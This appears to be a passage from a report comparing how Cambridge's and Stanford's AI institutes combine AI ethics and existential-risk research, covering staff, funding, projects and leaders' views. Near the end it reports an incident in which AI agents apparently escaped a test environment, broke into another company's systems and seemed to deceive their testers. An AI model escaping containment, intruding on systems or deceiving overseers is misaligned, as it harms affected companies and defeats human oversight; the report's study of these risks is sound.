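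Huw Price directed the new centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. The centre had partner sites at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Bostrom and Russell were already among the best-known people warning about superhuman AI. CFI covered both fields from the start, but only in that its founders had added some present-day topics to an existential-risk project.

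The plan also addressed the career problem that sceptics emphasise. It created about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought ten years of secure funding would let talented people expect lasting careers in the area. He hoped to supplement the grant with longer-term funds.

CFI opened in October 2016. A few months later, in *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, Armstrong (2017) interviewed its executive director, the philosopher Stephen Cave, about questions such as who is to blame when an AI kills someone and whether robots should have rights. These are questions in AI ethics, but they concern imagined machines more than the software then scoring job applicants.

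### Stories, race and gender

Work on justice at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) grew out of its research on stories. CFI's AI Narratives project, run with the Royal Society, studied how, in the English-speaking West, fiction and journalism about intelligent machines affect the research, reception and regulation of real ones. A second project, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind, studied the same question in other regions. CFI's *AI: Narratives and Justice* describes three further projects then in development, on the history of AI, on gender and on "decolonising" AI.

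Stories bear on justice because people imagined intelligent machines long before they could build them, so real systems arrive with meanings already attached. In August 2020, for instance, researchers at the centre argued that if the robots in films and stock photographs are nearly always white, audiences may come to picture a future without people of colour, according to a University of Cambridge news listing. The programme also deals with ordinary failures of deployed systems. One example it uses is Google's photo software, which labelled some Black people as gorillas. The company then simply removed the label.

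This work had its own staff, funders and publishers by the early 2020s. In 2022 CFI started a project on how to keep existing inequalities, such as gender and class inequality, out of new technology. In 2023 Oxford University Press published *Feminist AI*, a collection co-edited by Kerry McInerney, a CFI researcher on race, gender and political violence. *The Era of Global Risk*, CSER's introduction to existential risk, had appeared a month earlier.

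CFI now has five research programmes. "AI: Narratives and justice" is the closest to AI ethics, and "AI: Futures and responsibility" is the closest to existential-risk research. The others study the nature of intelligence, the effects of today's AI on fairness and democracy, and the process of making AI. So CFI already housed both fields, in separate programmes, before the 2023 merger.

### The merger of November 2023

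The University of Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) on 21 November 2023. It brought together the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). CHIA's staff build AI systems. Stephen Cave became the institute's director, and the University placed it in the School of Arts and Humanities.

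According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), the institute's mission is to "integrate rather than separate" insights from different disciplines. That is more ambitious than ITH's own description of an "umbrella structure" for centres that would continue in their respective areas. Cave used the same image in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, where he was glad to have the engineering and the ethics of technology "under one umbrella".

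He meant the gap between people who build AI and people who study its effects. CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, hoped the institute would bring those two groups together, and wanted people trained in the humanities to inform AI development. One of CHIA's doctoral students was improving "eye typing" for people who cannot use their hands. Korhonen's goals are a sensible reason for a merger, but an institute could achieve them all without an ethicist ever discussing extinction with anyone from CSER.

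CSER was also an odd partner for a dispute about AI, because much of its work is on other subjects. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists AI as one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risks. Matthew Connelly, CSER's director at the time of the merger, was writing about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements. An ethicist at CFI who wanted to argue about loss of control had only a handful of people at CSER to argue with.

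The University announced three research strands for the institute: lessons from Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI, and AI that responds to emotion. Misuse was a promising topic for the two centres to share because it covers both faked sexual images of real people and instructions for making a pathogen. News items on the institute's home page from April to July 2026 include the new projects "AI for Social Good", "Digital Ojar" and "Digital Wellbeing Observatory", and CFI members' work on an EU scientific panel. None of the items' titles suggests a project led jointly by CFI and CSER, though a title is weak evidence of who is involved.

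### A programme across two centres

AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), the main joint programme of CFI and CSER, is older than the merger. Its staff study which developments in AI could have long-lasting or extreme effects, look for measures that would help under many possible futures, and try to get governments and companies to adopt them. ÓhÉigeartaigh directs it and, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, co-founded CFI.

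AI:FAR joins two centres, but its work belongs mostly to existential-risk research. Of the nine papers from 2021 to 2024 in its *Futures and foresight* list, about half are on measuring what AI systems can do and how predictable they are. Others look for early warnings of transformative progress or survey the possible long-term effects of AI. Shahar Avin of CSER and three colleagues ran simulation games in which players act as competing AI developers and governments, and in 2024 they published what they learned about races between them. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's paper on long-term effects appeared at a leading AI ethics conference, so AI:FAR has sometimes addressed AI ethics researchers too. But none of the listed papers has an author from the justice programme.

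Around 2020 the programme was broader. Its work at the time, which AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes, included the following:

- Alexa Hagerty, one of its researchers, ran six months of small discussions and workshops with people in industry about making AI fairer, more transparent and easier to approach.
- Hagerty also led a project, which the innovation charity Nesta supported, on what members of the public think of software that claims to recognise emotions.
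- ÓhÉigeartaigh, Avin and Haydn Belfield worked with colleagues abroad on a long report, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, about how a developer could let outsiders check its claims of responsible conduct.
- Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone won a best-paper award at a European workshop for a method of identifying milestones that would signal a coming leap in AI.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* is about outside checks on developers, one of the areas where we would expect joint work if the case for a shared institute is right. Hagerty's work is straightforward AI ethics, done inside a programme on long-term risk. AI:FAR has since narrowed, and its staff now describe it as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations developing them. It still seems to be running, since CFI lists it among its current programmes and the 2026 staff list names ÓhÉigeartaigh as programme director.

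### The Global Politics of AI

One Cambridge project clearly meets the definition of a joint project, with leaders from both fields. McInerney and Belfield co-chaired the Global Politics of AI, which belonged to both AI:FAR and the justice programme and drew scholars from CFI and CSER. Belfield had worked at CSER for six years and, according to the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield*, wrote mostly about AI and security. McInerney also held a fellowship at the AI Now Institute in New York, a policy group critical of the large AI companies.

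The project mainly targeted the claim that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. People in the two fields can object to it for different reasons. An existential-risk researcher might worry that racing governments will let companies skip safety tests. McInerney is writing a book on how the "Yellow Peril", an old racist fear of East Asians, shapes the way people talk about AI and geopolitics. Both can ask officials to drop the metaphor without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, so the project is an example of what Stix and Maas recommended.

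The questions in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global Politics of AI* fall into three streams:

| Stream | Some of its questions | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics as a global project | What does "arms race" talk do to diplomacy? What agreements would the risks of transformative AI require? | Both fields |
| AI and colonialism | Does the industry repeat colonial patterns in its use of labour, raw materials and languages? | AI ethics |
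| AI across borders | How do surveillance tools spread between countries? What do border-control systems owe to older nationalist projects? | AI ethics |

Only the first stream really needed both chairs. The money also came from the ethics side, because the project was part of a programme on just and sustainable AI that the universities of Cambridge and Bonn run with a grant from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator.

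The project's page lists no publications, refers readers to the centre's calendar for events, and gives no date later than February 2024. Neither chair appears in ITH's 2026 staff lists. Those lists have gaps, but the simplest explanation is that the project ended or lost both its leaders. Cambridge researchers are still working on the subject, but the shared institute is no longer the obvious place for it. In June 2026 a separate group at the University's school of public policy published a book of essays against the arms-race idea (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, 2026).

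The project may also explain why AI:FAR's list of people looks more mixed than its publications. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists 14 people, including McInerney, Eleanor Drage and Jonnie Penn, who also fit job titles on the justice programme's list. The Global Politics of AI page lists ten people by job title, and each title matches someone among the 14. Most of the justice scholars on AI:FAR's list were therefore probably there because of this one project.

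### Papers written across the two groups

The publications that CFI, CSER and AI:FAR describe include very few papers with authors from both groups. The table sets out the nearest candidates.

| Paper | Cambridge-linked authors | Does it cross the fields? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) | Cave, ÓhÉigeartaigh | Yes, but it is about the divide itself |
| Ethics of using AI to manage a pandemic (under review around the end of 2020) | Cave, Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Rafael Calvo | Yes |
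| AI in the response to Covid-19, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2020) | Asaf Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram, ÓhÉigeartaigh | Its subject is a present harm, but it has no author from the justice programme |
| Inequality and AI in the response to Covid-19 (planned in 2020) | Hagerty | An AI:FAR researcher with partners at two London institutes |

For a while, Covid-19 gave existential-risk researchers and ethicists a common subject, as supporters of a shared institute hope to do. Existential-risk researchers had a real global disaster to study, and it raised questions that ethicists already worked on, such as who is harmed when hospitals and governments rush to adopt untested software. But even then, Hagerty's partners on inequality came from the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, not from CFI's justice programme.

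The two clearest papers were both co-written by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had been running neighbouring centres since 2016. Without their papers, which the sceptics' test excludes, the table has no cross-field papers. Both papers also predate ITH. These bibliographies are incomplete, and there may well be other joint papers. Still, if the merger had caused a surge, some sign of it ought to have appeared in the three years since.

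The merger was a small change because CFI had contained both fields for years. A comparison with Cambridge before 2016 would be more interesting, but it is almost impossible to make because CFI itself started the justice programme.

### Who holds the posts

The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*, its 2026 staff list, names 27 academics. By their titles, 20 belong to CFI, five to CHIA and two to CSER, and nobody belongs to two centres. The list omits at least two CSER academics, Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci, whom the institute announced a year ago. Counting them, CSER still has about a fifth as many academics as CFI. The institute's co-directors are now the directors of CFI and CHIA, and neither comes from CSER.

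Hammer and Marcoci were among six new assistant professors that the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced in October 2025, two for each centre.

| Name | Centre | Post | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel Goldstein | CHIA | Cognitive Science and AI | Unconscious thought, as a way to understand consciousness |
| Umang Bhatt | CHIA | Trustworthy AI | Transparent, fair and accountable systems |
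| Charlotte Hammer | CSER | Global Risk and Resilience | Infectious disease and health security |
| Alexandru Marcoci | CSER | Global Risk and Resilience, with a focus on AI | Effects of AI on social and democratic institutions |
| Dorian Peters | CFI | Ethical Design | Technology for health, wellbeing and learning |
| Lucius Caviola | CFI | Social Science of AI | AI's effects on society, and the psychology of moral decisions |

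If the case for a shared institute is right, its posts should be built around problems that need both fields. ITH defined none of these posts that way and placed each in a single centre, as the sceptics would expect. The new staff are nevertheless hard to sort into the two fields. Marcoci holds a post in an existential-risk centre but studies harm to democratic institutions, a standard subject in AI ethics. He also had ties to CFI's researchers before he got the job, because he co-wrote *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with ÓhÉigeartaigh and others. Caviola studies both AI's social effects and moral psychology, which would suit either field, because people's judgements about whose interests count affect how they rank a distant catastrophe against an injustice today.

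Another recent name at CFI is Christoph Winter, University Assistant Professor of Law and AI. A law post could also serve both existential-risk and AI ethics research, since both deal with liability. But the post allows its holder to work in both fields without requiring it, and the job title doesn't show which field the holder's papers will belong to.

Some people have held posts in both centres or moved from one to the other. Belfield was a research associate at CSER and a research fellow at CFI at the same time, working on AI security in both posts, which seems to be the closest Cambridge has come to a shared appointment. ÓhÉigeartaigh was CSER's interim director until July 2023, and *New CSER Director* (2023) reported that he would stay at CSER and concentrate on AI governance and safety. By 2026 he was on the staff list under CFI. CSER's other work is on nuclear weapons, disease and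 the environment, and a good deal of Cambridge's research on catastrophic risk from AI now happens inside CFI, so the division between the centres no longer matches the division between existential-risk and AI ethics research.

CSER's staff designed CFI around long-term safety, but ten years later its executive director, Rachel Adams, is a specialist in present-day inequality. Globethics lists Adams's research subjects as AI policy, decolonisation, gender and human rights. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, wrote *The New Empire of AI*, on global inequality, and helped to lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy.

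S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became CSER's director in March 2025. Amadae works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, Amadae is finishing a book on "computational tyranny", the growing hold of digital media over how people communicate and relate to one another, which is a topic an ethicist could also have chosen. Adams and Amadae are both concerned with power over people who have little say in how the technology works, which gives the two centres a better shared subject than "AI" or "the future".

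### Pluralism and the apocalypse

Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI when ITH opened, called CFI "the most genuinely interdisciplinary place I've ever worked" and said its staff had none of the tribalism found elsewhere in universities. She hoped the three centres would integrate further and "almost model a kind of productive pluralism".

Peters said this to the University's publicity staff on the day of the launch, so it expresses a hope for ITH and praise for CFI. Her evidence is that colleagues respect one another's methods. She works on design for wellbeing, and in her examples philosophers and social scientists help engineers, for instance by getting software to give people a good reason when it asks for their data. An institute can be very good at this kind of exchange without addressing the dispute over extinction.

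Drage co-directs one of CFI's programmes, in the same institute as a centre for studying human extinction, but has a much less conciliatory public message. The publisher Hachette introduces Drage's book on AI with the distraction argument, complaining that people are obsessed with whether AI will bring utopia or apocalypse and that these obsessions "thwart efforts to make meaningful change" in an industry with real problems. These problems include biased police algorithms and "state capture by big tech", meaning that companies gain so much influence over governments that the governments act for them. The remedies come from feminism, reparative justice and climate politics.

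Peters and Drage can both be right. Drage criticises billionaires and companies, and someone can think apocalyptic talk serves their interests and still like a colleague who studies nuclear winter. Some of the concerns also overlap. Drage writes about rich men trying to cheat death, and Cave, who argues against immortality, worries that life-extension research funded by some of the world's richest people could break education systems and career structures. AI:FAR studies the companies developing the most powerful systems. Researchers who fear state capture and researchers who fear that governments will fail to restrain a dangerous developer are both asking whether a state can still tell a company to stop.

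The publication lists and project pages contain no work from that overlap, such as a paper in which Drage and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue about whether corporate power or loss of control is the more urgent reason to regulate. Productive pluralism would eventually lead to such work. The lists and pages fit better with the "compartmentalized coexistence" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

### Who pays

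CFI's founding grant was for ten years, and CFI turned ten in October 2026. It still describes itself as funded by the Leverhulme Trust. Much of the other money that CFI and CSER staff have raised is for particular projects and people, and goes to the two fields separately.

| Funder | What the money was for | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust | £10 million over ten years | CFI as a whole |
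| Future of Life Institute | $1 million grant, and support that paid for a five-year director's post | CSER |
| Stiftung Mercator | Just and sustainable AI, with Bonn | CFI, mainly its justice work |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind | Stories about AI around the world | CFI, justice programme |
| UK Research and Innovation, a public body | A fellowship for Beryl Pong | CFI |
| Google | CHIA's first funding partnership, October 2023 | CHIA |

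The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology and published the 2023 letter that Gebru and her co-authors disowned. Its grant summary, *University of Cambridge*, describes its support as essential to recruiting Connelly as CSER's director. He started in July 2023, but Amadae had replaced him by March 2025, less than two years into a post with five years of funding. The sums on the ethics side are of a similar order. Retail Week's speaker biography, *Kerry McInerney*, values the AI ethics project McInerney worked on, probably the Mercator project, at €1.9 million.

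This separate funding is some evidence against the fear that one field will deprive the other of money. No donor on the list had to choose between a post on extinction and one on discrimination, and the justice programme grew inside a centre that existential-risk researchers had designed. But Cambridge is an easy case, because the largest donor was a general research charity with no stake in the dispute between the fields. The fear of a takeover concerns donors who care mainly about extinction, and at Cambridge those donors funded CSER.

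The evidence is mixed on the other version of the takeover fear, that established academic fields will squeeze out existential-risk research. CSER is now much the smaller of the two centres, and Cave, Korhonen and Adams, who lead the institute and CFI, come from other subjects. But CSER got two of the six assistant professors in 2025, which suggests that ethics is not absorbing the field. AI:FAR also continues, and CSER's staff are still free to choose topics such as nuclear war, on which they helped to launch an open course in May 2026.

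Separate funding also explains why so little joint work has lasted. The Mercator grant paid for the one project with a chair from each field, and that project seems to have faded within a few years. CFI's staff can also find attractive jobs elsewhere. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reports that Henry Shevlin, the associate director who runs CFI's teaching, joined the company in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. He kept a part-time post at CFI. Whittlestone, who wrote or co-wrote much of the work between the fields from those years, left in 2021.

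The University may have become the most important funder. Several of CFI's academics, including Peters, Caviola and Winter, now have titles that Cambridge normally gives to its regular teaching staff, and the six people who joined in 2025 arrived in time to teach that year. ITH's centres run master's degrees and have added doctoral places, so student fees probably cover some of these salaries, though neither CFI nor ITH publishes the figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh's hope of lasting careers in the area may be met through lecturing posts more than through grants. If so, the two centres' staff will share students, which was one of the few things that kept partnerships going at Stanford.

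## Stanford: an institute whose leaders put present harms first

Fei-Fei Li, the founding director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), said publicly in 2023 that she worried more about AI's present harms than about human extinction. James Landay, who has run the institute alone since May 2026, has publicly taken much the same view. Some existential-risk researchers fear that a better-established field will squeeze theirs out, and HAI is therefore a good place to look for this. The test is imperfect because HAI had no existential-risk programme when it opened in 2019, but we can still see whether people who study extreme risks can get posts, money and a hearing there.

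### A small core and a large membership

Stanford HAI has few people of its own. Its 2024–25 annual report lists three co-directors, about 20 associate directors and senior fellows, 16 postdoctoral fellows and six policy fellows. Nearly all the senior people are professors with a home department, and most of the 400 or more scholars in HAI's network are even more loosely affiliated.

The case for a shared institute is strongest where its directors have money to give out, as HAI's do. HAI spent $34.5 million that year, and over four-fifths of its income came from gifts and similar sources. It awarded $5.7 million through its own grant schemes: $3 million in Hoffman-Yee grants for a few ambitious teams, $2.3 million in seed grants for newer ideas, and the rest in cloud computing credits. Its industry programmes funded more than 50 further projects.

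HAI wants its grants to cross disciplines, but they rarely bring together AI ethics and existential-risk research. Dora Demszky, who studies education, used a seed grant and other Stanford money to work with computer scientists on a platform that adapts middle-school maths lessons to individual pupils. Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* reports the latest Hoffman-Yee grants, which total $3.5 million for seven teams working in medicine, science, law and education.

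In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, which runs a large computing cluster and has research centres in subjects from astrophysics to neuroscience. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), the combined institute kept HAI's name, and Landay, previously one of three co-directors, became sole director. Li is still a senior fellow and now advises the university's president on AI and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. The third co-director, John Etchemendy, stayed on as a senior fellow and adviser. The merger added data scientists and computing power but no group working on existential risk or AI ethics, so if anything both fields now make up a smaller share of the institute's work.

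HAI's annual report lists ten centres, labs and collaborations as parts of the institute. Few of them deal mainly with either field.

| Centre or lab | Main work | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Techniques for showing that AI systems behave safely | AI safety |
| Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) | Building and testing large general-purpose models | Both |
| One Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence (AI100) | Periodic reports on AI's effects on work and life | Both |
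| Digital Economy Lab | AI's effects on jobs and growth | Both, in part |
| Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab | Evidence and software for better government | AI ethics |
| RAISE Health | Responsible use of AI in medicine | AI ethics |
| Golub Capital Social Impact Lab | Digital tools for charities and public services | Neither |
| Open Virtual Assistant Lab | More reliable AI assistants | Neither |
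| Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab | General AI research | Neither |
| Stanford Emerging Technology Review | Explaining new technologies to American leaders | Neither |

### What Li and Landay think about extinction

Li's best-known statement is in the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, where she says that "here and now" risks worry her more than existential ones. She explained why in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* in November 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton was warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence. She respected the worry and thought people should discuss it, but said that other risks were "more pressing and urgent", such as misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy.

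She called these "catastrophic risks to society", widening the term much as Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wanted to widen "safety". She also worried that universities could not afford research on large models, because a single one cost hundreds of millions of dollars. She wanted the American government to pay for public research, including laboratories like CERN, the European particle-physics centre. Many existential-risk researchers would support that too.

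Li's ranking is hard to fault if "urgent" means that people are already getting hurt. It is a less reliable guide to what a university should study, because some problems take so long to solve that work has to start well before they cause harm. Her interview is also three years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

Landay has been blunter. HAI's website carries the headlines *Real AI Threats Are Disinformation, Bias, And Lack Of Transparency* and *Why This Stanford Expert Isn't Worried About AI Starting A Nuclear War*, both about him. His HAI profile page links to a September 2026 *San Francisco Examiner* item in which he calls for more transparency and "less doomerism".

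His published views on superintelligence are mostly forecasts. In *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), his biggest prediction was that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2026. He also expected the largest models to level off because developers were running out of good data. The first prediction is modest, since even people who expect such systems soon mostly gave later dates. The second has held up poorly. HAI's own AI100 project reported in November 2026 that AI had advanced faster than both expectations and governance. Neither forecast addresses the existential-risk argument, which is about what would happen if people built such a system.

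In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Landay said that AI had changed life faster than HAI's founders expected, leaving much less time to shape it for the public good. He wanted to study its effects on jobs, education and the way companies organise work, and the piece does not mention catastrophic risk. He also wants designers to consider whole communities as well as a product's users.

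The leaders' priorities affect at least one dispute between the fields, over whether developers should release powerful models openly. Landay says HAI's defining commitment will be openness, including open code, data and models, because nobody can tell whether a system is safe without knowing what is in it. HAI members can still argue for the restrictions that some existential-risk researchers want, but the institute has taken the other side.

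### A law on catastrophic risk

Although Li puts present harms first, she has also worked on rules for extreme risks. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked her and two other academics to lead a group on how California should govern the most powerful models. Other HAI researchers contributed to the group's report, which came out in June 2025. HAI describes the report as a reference point in the debates that led to Senate Bill 53, the state's first significant law on such models. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

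HAI benefits from making its influence sound large, and legislators had other reasons to act. Still, the law fits the kind of agreement Stix and Maas recommended, because people in both fields can support mandatory disclosure for their own reasons.

Scholars from HAI and CRFM developed this reasoning in a *Science* article with colleagues at Berkeley, Harvard, Princeton and elsewhere. They argue that policymakers should adopt policies that produce evidence about AI's risks, rather than only wait for it. For example, a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents would help show how common such incidents are. Li, Landay and their critics could all use that information, since much of their disagreement is about probabilities.

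### A seminar, a debate and a conference

HAI has also hosted people who put extinction risk first. Vael Gates held a postdoctoral post at HAI and at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). In 2022 Gates gave an HAI seminar called "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", and told the audience that it was really about risks from advanced AI.

Gates (2022) spent the first 23 minutes on the case for existential risk, most of which was familiar. Gates added that the usual engineering approach of releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it might not work for a system capable enough to resist correction. Engineers may have only one chance to get such a system's goals right.

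Gates spent the rest of the talk on interviews with AI researchers. Gates had emailed people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment. When Gates asked which risks worried them, they also mentioned bias, privacy, surveillance and military uses. Gates chose to concentrate on general AI partly because its risks had received relatively little attention.

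Gates's post was split between an AI institute and a security centre, but it does not meet the definition of a shared appointment because the research was on advanced AI. The post does show that HAI would let a junior researcher argue under its name that AI might kill everyone. Gates put the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum as something to send to people new to the arguments, and invited others to give the first part themselves without crediting anyone. That is closer to recruiting for one field than to an exchange between two. Stanford's organised work on existential risk was also mostly outside HAI. CISAC housed the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, from which the MATS training programme grew.

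According to Stanford HAI's *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2021), Etchemendy moderated a 75-minute debate of that name on 4 March 2021, with Salomé Viljoen and Meg Young as captains of the two teams. HAI advertised the event, but the speakers were members of the Digital Life Initiative, a research group at Cornell Tech in New York. Both captains are AI ethics scholars who study how companies and governments should handle data and algorithms. The announcement included the questions of whether robots would take over the planet and whether worrying about intelligent machines was "a red herring". The event was mainly AI ethics scholars debating the central claim of existential-risk research, and the people who believed that claim most strongly do not seem to have been there.

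HAI later organised a conference on AI regulators with the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. The first day took place at Hoover and dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. This is closer to a joint event, although Hoover is not a centre for either field.

### The Center for AI Safety and other shared ground

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is formally part of HAI, though it is slightly older than the institute. It has no connection with the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-directs the Stanford centre, and Dorsa Sadigh, one of its founding faculty, are HAI senior fellows. HAI lists Duncan Eddy, the centre's executive director, as a postdoctoral fellow.

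The overlap in staff is weaker evidence of work on existential risk than the centre's name suggests. The centre's mission is to develop rigorous ways of building trustworthy systems and establishing confidence in how they behave. Kochenderfer is an aeronautics professor known for work on software that prevents aircraft collisions. This work fits the broad engineering tradition that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in most of the safety literature. Even so, Gates counted the centre's researchers among the academics working on long-term safety.

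One paper from the overlap does look like joint work. Kochenderfer, a safety engineer, and others wrote about how organisations without strong central control can govern AI responsibly, a subject usually studied by responsible-AI researchers. HAI's industry money supported the work. It is only one paper, and it is not about catastrophic risk.

The Digital Economy Lab may have gone further. Its agenda includes the economics of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it ran a two-week course on the subject for 40 doctoral students. Two of HAI's 16 postdoctoral fellows, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, are economists who had already written about existential risk. Trammell co-wrote a paper on whether faster economic growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Halperin co-wrote one arguing that interest rates would be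 higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would make people rich or kill them.

The lab also uses payroll records to study whether young people are losing jobs because of AI, one of the harms Li puts first. Its economists can move between the two subjects without facing the career problem that sceptics describe, because they use the same methods for both and seek jobs in the same profession.

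CRFM, which Percy Liang directs, offers the best technical example. It tested 78 language models on five safety datasets and publishes the scores. One dataset checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. Another checks whether it refuses dangerous requests, even when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. A model has to do well on both to rank near the top, which is close to the joint test that Roytburg and Miller proposed. None of the five measures a model's readiness to deceive its testers or escape their control.

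HAI also says that CRFM influenced the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI, the first version of what is now the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs that project, which covers bias and privacy as well as the misuse of AI and loss of control. Rishi Bommasani of HAI was one of the writers, as were Yejin Choi and Deborah Raji, who were then at other institutions. HAI recruited Choi in 2025 and announced in October 2026 that Raji was joining to work on who is responsible when AI causes harm.

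### The Ethics and Society Review

HAI has also used its grants to make researchers think about harm. In the United States, university boards review research on people, but federal rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. A board would protect the volunteers whose photographs train a face-recognition system, for instance, but not the people whom the police later misidentify with it. In 2020 Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who is now an HAI senior fellow, and several Stanford colleagues started the Ethics and Society Review to cover that gap. It works as follows:

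1. Applicants for an HAI grant add a short statement about the harm their project could do to society, to particular groups and to the world, and how they will reduce it.
2. HAI judges the proposals on their merits, as any funder would.
3. A panel from several disciplines reads the statements for the proposals that HAI wants to fund. It can accept a statement or ask the researchers to think again.
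4. HAI releases the money once the researchers have completed the review.

Bernstein and his colleagues published the results of the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals, in 2021. The issues the panel raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use (the possibility that someone could use the work to cause harm) and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

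These answers are encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the people who designed the review also ran the survey, and the researchers wanted grants from the same institute. A better test would compare finished projects with similar ones that had no review.

Extinction and loss of control are not among the panel's most common concerns. Catastrophic risk would most likely come up under dual use, which would cover a model that designs medicines but could also design toxins. Applicants have to consider harm to society as a whole, so the process doesn't exclude more extreme possibilities. Whether the panel raises them depends largely on who sits on it, and HAI could easily add a researcher who studies loss of control.

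### How much space each field gets

HAI's 2024–25 annual report does not mention existential risk. It mentions safety several times, in connection with CRFM's tests, medical AI and students' placements with policy organisations. Of the nine policy briefs HAI published that year, one was about adjusting medical algorithms for race and another was about fairness in Medicare payments.

The AI Index, HAI's yearly collection of statistics about AI, reaches far more people. Readers had downloaded the 2025 edition 114,497 times by September of that year. It had a chapter on responsible AI, which covered safety alongside privacy, fairness and transparency, but no chapter on catastrophic risk. The 2026 edition has a more anxious tone. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) warned that the systems needed to govern, evaluate and understand AI were "falling dangerously behind".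 An existential-risk researcher would agree, but the announcement went on to stress environmental impact, transparency and who benefits from AI.

HAI's events changed more in the second half of 2026. On 22 September, six days after the item about doomerism, HAI published *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a panel on whether humans could lose control of AI. The discussion started from an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, pointed out that hundreds of agents had worked together over a long period. Surya Ganguli, a physicist, thought that groups of interacting models were a different scientific problem from single models.

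Rob Reich, who holds a chair in the social ethics of science and technology, was most troubled by what looked like deliberate deception. He said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern." The panellists' proposals included independent testing, more transparency and public oversight, all of which AI ethics researchers had wanted for years. In November HAI also advertised a talk by an OpenAI speaker on AI systems that speed up AI research, a central subject in arguments about losing control of AI.

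The three panellists, an ethicist and two scientists, all belonged to HAI, and none of them became known for existential-risk research. They took up that field's main question because an event had raised it. This gives some support to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's idea that shared problems bring people together.

### Tolerance, with a growing interest

HAI mostly tolerates work on existential risk. Integrating it with AI ethics would require grants, posts or regular projects that depended on both fields, and the Ethics and Society Review, which came closest to reaching every grant-holder, did not commonly raise extreme risks. "Neglect" would be too harsh, because the institute gave Gates a post, has a safety centre among its members and employs economists who have written about extinction. There is also no sign that Li or Landay stopped anyone from working on existential risk.

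Existential-risk research has stayed small at HAI, as the existential-risk version of the takeover argument predicts. But it started from almost nothing, and HAI's published accounts show no large gift for it, so the lack of a donor may explain its size better than the leaders' views do. Those views matter most in decisions the directors make themselves, such as the commitment to openness and the list of societal effects that the merged institute will study.

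Landay now wants HAI to support teams of 20 to 30 people, with engineers and designers as well as professors, to work on problems too big for one laboratory. One such team could study how to detect and stop AI agents that escape their tests, which could need Reich, Raji and Kochenderfer together. HAI has the money and the people to start that team, and Li and Landay would not have to change their minds about which risks come first.

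## Mila: responsible AI and its founder's turn to catastrophic risk

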